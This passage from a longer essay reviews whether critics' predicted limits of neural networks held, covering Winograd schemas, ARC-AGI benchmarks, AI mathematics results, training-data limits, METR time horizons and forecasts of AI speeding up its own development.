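The two accounts may describe different models, since Google released several that autumn. They also had different purposes. A safety report is more reassuring if AI is not speeding up its own development, while an executive whose laboratory has just recovered has reason to make its methods sound powerful. Neither account includes a breakdown that others could check. If Kavukcuoglu is right, it is even harder to separate the contribution of ideas from that of scale, because some of the new ideas now come from models that owe much of their ability to computing power.

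## Did the predicted limits hold?

Critics had predicted that neural networks would fail at particular tasks, however much data and computing power they had. Some of these predictions were specific enough to check.

### Pronouns

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A program has to work out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Researchers call these sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who wrote an early example. Levesque wanted sentences that a program could resolve only by using knowledge of the objects described, not statistics about words.

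The best program in a 2016 contest on working out what pronouns refer to got 58% right, not much better than guessing. Four years later, GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on this kind of test, depending on how many examples its prompt contained. Brown and colleagues found that 45% of the test sentences overlapped with GPT-3's training text, but leaving those out lowered the score by less than three points. GPT-3 had no special component for pronouns and was trained without reinforcement learning, so large-scale pretraining was enough to pass this test.

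In 2022 Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Gary Marcus and others. They accepted that programs had beaten the test, but not that the programs had common sense. GPT-3's results support their caution. It scored only 78% on WinoGrande, a larger collection that leaves out many easy clues, while people score about 94%. But the critics who designed the original test were wrong to expect that a program without common sense would fail it.

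### Marcus's test cases

Marcus's 2018 claim that networks could not learn a word from its definition, which he illustrated with the invented word "schmister", also did not hold. Two years later, Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote about people who screeged at each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream.

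Marcus and Davis soon found other failures. In one story they gave GPT-3, a person with a bad cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Such examples lose their value as tests once they are famous, because later models may have been trained on text about them.

Predictions about the future are harder to spoil in this way. In May 2022 Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

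- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The last of these predicted limits was the closest to being overcome by late 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them also in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, though this does not show that AI could do the same for any manuscript. They also mention Bun, a program of 500,000 lines that AI helped to rewrite in another programming language in under two weeks. But the AI was working from an existing program, which is a far more exact specification than a description in English,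 so this does not meet Marcus's condition.

The prediction about the cook looks safest. In a November 2026 debate reported by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would be able to control robots for simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Running an unfamiliar kitchen is much harder than folding laundry.

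### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers is little help, and the rules use only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test.

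As programs improved, Chollet and his colleagues released harder versions:

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3; 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24.03% for the 2025 contest winner | 91.25% for the 2026 contest winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.51% for the best leading model in March 2026 | 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 100% with an adapted setup |

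The contest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contestants could not use the largest commercial models because their programs had to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Several copies of the model write programs that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and test them on the examples. Another step inspects the surviving programs and revises their answers. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored most of the rest at three bits per weight so that the system would fit on four modest GPUs. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, and Frieder concluded that no single component was responsible for the result.

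In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used evolutionary search, with no neural network, to look for short programs that explained each puzzle. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using only 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. Combined with the neural program that had won the year before, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either managed alone. Marcus had recommended this kind of combination, but in Frieder's much stronger system, the language model wrote the symbolic programs itself.

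### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a program needs with the number people need on their first attempt, so a program that wins by trying everything scores badly.

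*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best score on the hidden games was 0.51% in March 2026 and had risen to only 7.78% by July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top score. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and links. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, because it did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI kept this reasoning and condensed the older parts to save space, the model's scores tripled.

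Zeng and colleagues went further and told models how to approach the games. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. Two of Anthropic's Claude models scored about 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. That score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because developers can study the public games in advance. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result.

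GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did almost as well on hidden games without being told to write programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapted harness that preserves its reasoning. The gap widened when the model had less time to reason, with scores of 38.6% and 98.4%.

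*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only half right. The adapted harness helped a great deal, but it improved the model's memory without giving it any knowledge of the ARC-AGI-3 games. With the standard harness, the best verified score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months, which a change of harness cannot explain. GPT-6.2 Astra then raised it to 70.3%. Even a perfect score on these games is a narrower achievement than it sounds, since TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) found users complaining of failures in ordinary use.

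ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra solved the games. The model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. These results are good evidence for Marcus's long-held view that intelligence needs rules with variables, and equally good evidence that a network can learn such rules in training, without a designer building them in.

### Original mathematics

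FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for "several years at least". Less than two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set.

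Unsolved problems are a better test of originality, because nobody has written down the answers. Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models knew so much yet never connected two ideas to make a discovery. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) describes how quickly that question became outdated. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they struggled with school competitions. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving obscure open problems, and then an OpenAI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

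The problem is whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out flowing smoothly must always continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. The official statement of the problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's system proved that the flow can break down under such a force.

Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic puzzles. The list also includes a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

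Critics who expected AI to fail at original proofs were wrong. A narrower prediction, that AI would not ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, has held up better. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there is "very little evidence" that it can do either. Patel accepts that progress has been fastest in tasks such as finding counterexamples, but answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without the abilities Ord describes. The two views are compatible, and Patel also thinks that inventing group theory mattered far more than settling any single conjecture.

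Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson suggests why training might not supply this ability soon. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, but it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was worth having. Nobody could have scored group theory when it was invented. Tao told Patel that AI had made papers broader but not deeper, and he expected people working with AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

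### What did the successes depend on?

Larger pretrained models raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 0% to 5% in four years. Then o3, a reasoning model, reached 87.5%. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, both the 5% and the 87.5% came from the same pretrained network, and the increase came from reinforcement learning, extra computing for each puzzle, and training on most of the published practice puzzles.

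Chollet was right that pretraining alone would do badly on the ARC puzzles, at least at the sizes anyone tried, but people who thought neural networks could never solve them were wrong. The later results came from a combination of methods. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and the best ARC systems also test candidate solutions by running programs.

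The combination has helped more in some areas than in others. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had accelerated and found them on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had worked hard on both subjects, and both have answers that a computer can check.

Some critics had estimated where the limit would be. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On this curve, a model reaches 90% after about 10²⁵ training calculations and 95% after 5.6 times as many. More computing hardly improves its score after that. But scores on any test with a maximum of 100 have to flatten near the top, even if the models keep getting better at other things. In early 2026 the leading models scored near the top on MMLU-Pro but near zero on ARC-AGI-3. Shukla's practical advice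 held up better than the curve, since it included giving models more time to think and improving the later stages of training.

### Learning on the job

Despite these successes, there is still a serious case that AI is missing important ideas. The case is based on how models learn, and several of the people making it did much to create modern AI.

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", told Patel in September 2025 that large language models were a dead end. He objected that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. An animal also keeps learning all its life, while a language model's weights don't change with use after training ends. Sutton thought language models might become another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and programs that learn from their own experience could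 overtake them.

Reinforcement learning addresses part of this, since models now learn from whether their attempts succeed, but it does not address the point about learning after training. Patel had explained that problem earlier in 2025 by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, hearing the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student got only one attempt, and the teacher then wrote notes for the next student. No notes would be good enough to let a beginner play well. People who work with a language model for months are in roughly this teacher's position.

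The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this complaint well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it kept its earlier reasoning and 70.3% when it had to rely on its notes. Better memory was enough for games that last a few hours at most, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for a job that takes years to learn.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever had once said that neural networks needed only compute and data to do amazing things, but in November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research. In his view, models generalize dramatically worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He compared a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who also does well, but after only 100 hours, to have the better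 career.

By Matt Mahoney's estimate, a person encounters about a gigabyte of text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which at about four characters each is more than a terabyte, or over a thousand times as much. Newer models have been trained on far more.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tested how well a network could learn from very little data by training a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with no other text or pictures. Training took an hour and a half on one GPU. The model solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. This is impressive for 67 cents, though people need no practice puzzles.

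But people also bring years of experience to the test, so a trained model can be compared with an adult. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, so it learned these unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people did. The inefficiency is mostly in the earlier training.

### Running out of text

This inefficiency matters more if text is running out. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from Hoffmann's formula, this is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion calculations, or 2.7 × 10²⁸, about 86,000 times as many as GPT-3 took. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, a model will use all of this text around 2028.

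Reusing text delays the limit only briefly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes through its data as from the same amount of new text. Four times the tokens would suit a model with four times the parameters, and training it takes 16 times the compute, which is another two years of growth in compute.

Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. That already works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can throw out wrong answers. It is harder to see how a model could produce its own reliable data about history or good judgement.

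Yann LeCun expects the solution to come from video and other data from the senses. He calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second. This comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds *world models*, which predict how a scene will change when somebody acts in it. His design predicts a learned representation of the scene instead of every pixel, leaving out details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. It plans by trying out actions in this representation before taking them.

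GPT-6 Astra seems to have built something similar for each ARC-AGI-3 game, as a set of written rules. But those games have only 4,096 cells, which change one turn at a time. A kitchen is far harder to describe in rules, so LeCun could still be right about robots.

### How long a task can a model finish?

LeCun had also given a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. If a model makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% chance of a mistake, a model gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never correct its mistakes.

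The evaluation group METR measures something close to this. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of checkable tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. A task that long takes a model many thousands of steps, so to finish it half the time the model must be correcting most of its mistakes.

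The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

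Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

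AI appears to do much worse in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations gave a task length of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Part of this gap may exist because some tasks that employees give to AI are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But real projects are also messier than test problems, and it is often unclear what would count as success.

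Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Could AI find the missing ideas?

Patel had been one of the better-known people arguing that missing learning abilities would hold AI back. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

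In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still makes the old objection that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He changed his mind because he thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models do best. In his view, the two are alike because researchers can test whether a new method makes training more efficient without having a theory of why. On this view, models do not need to learn as people do in order to discover how to build models that can.

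Patel supports this by citing a friend, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier because other researchers had already seen most of what attention could do. A persistent program that had read all their papers might have combined their findings.

Patel also cites METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't easily assess the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

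The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks, because a new AI design can be harder to check than a proof. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but Gundlach and colleagues warned that the next great design might not stand out in a small experiment. Checking such a design takes a great deal of computing, and METR found models weak at the kind of judgement needed to choose which ideas to test that way. Patel's argument works better for ideas whose benefits appear in small experiments.

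Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50%. Both thought the chance was high enough that the world needed a plan. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence, and Erdil predicted an AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam.
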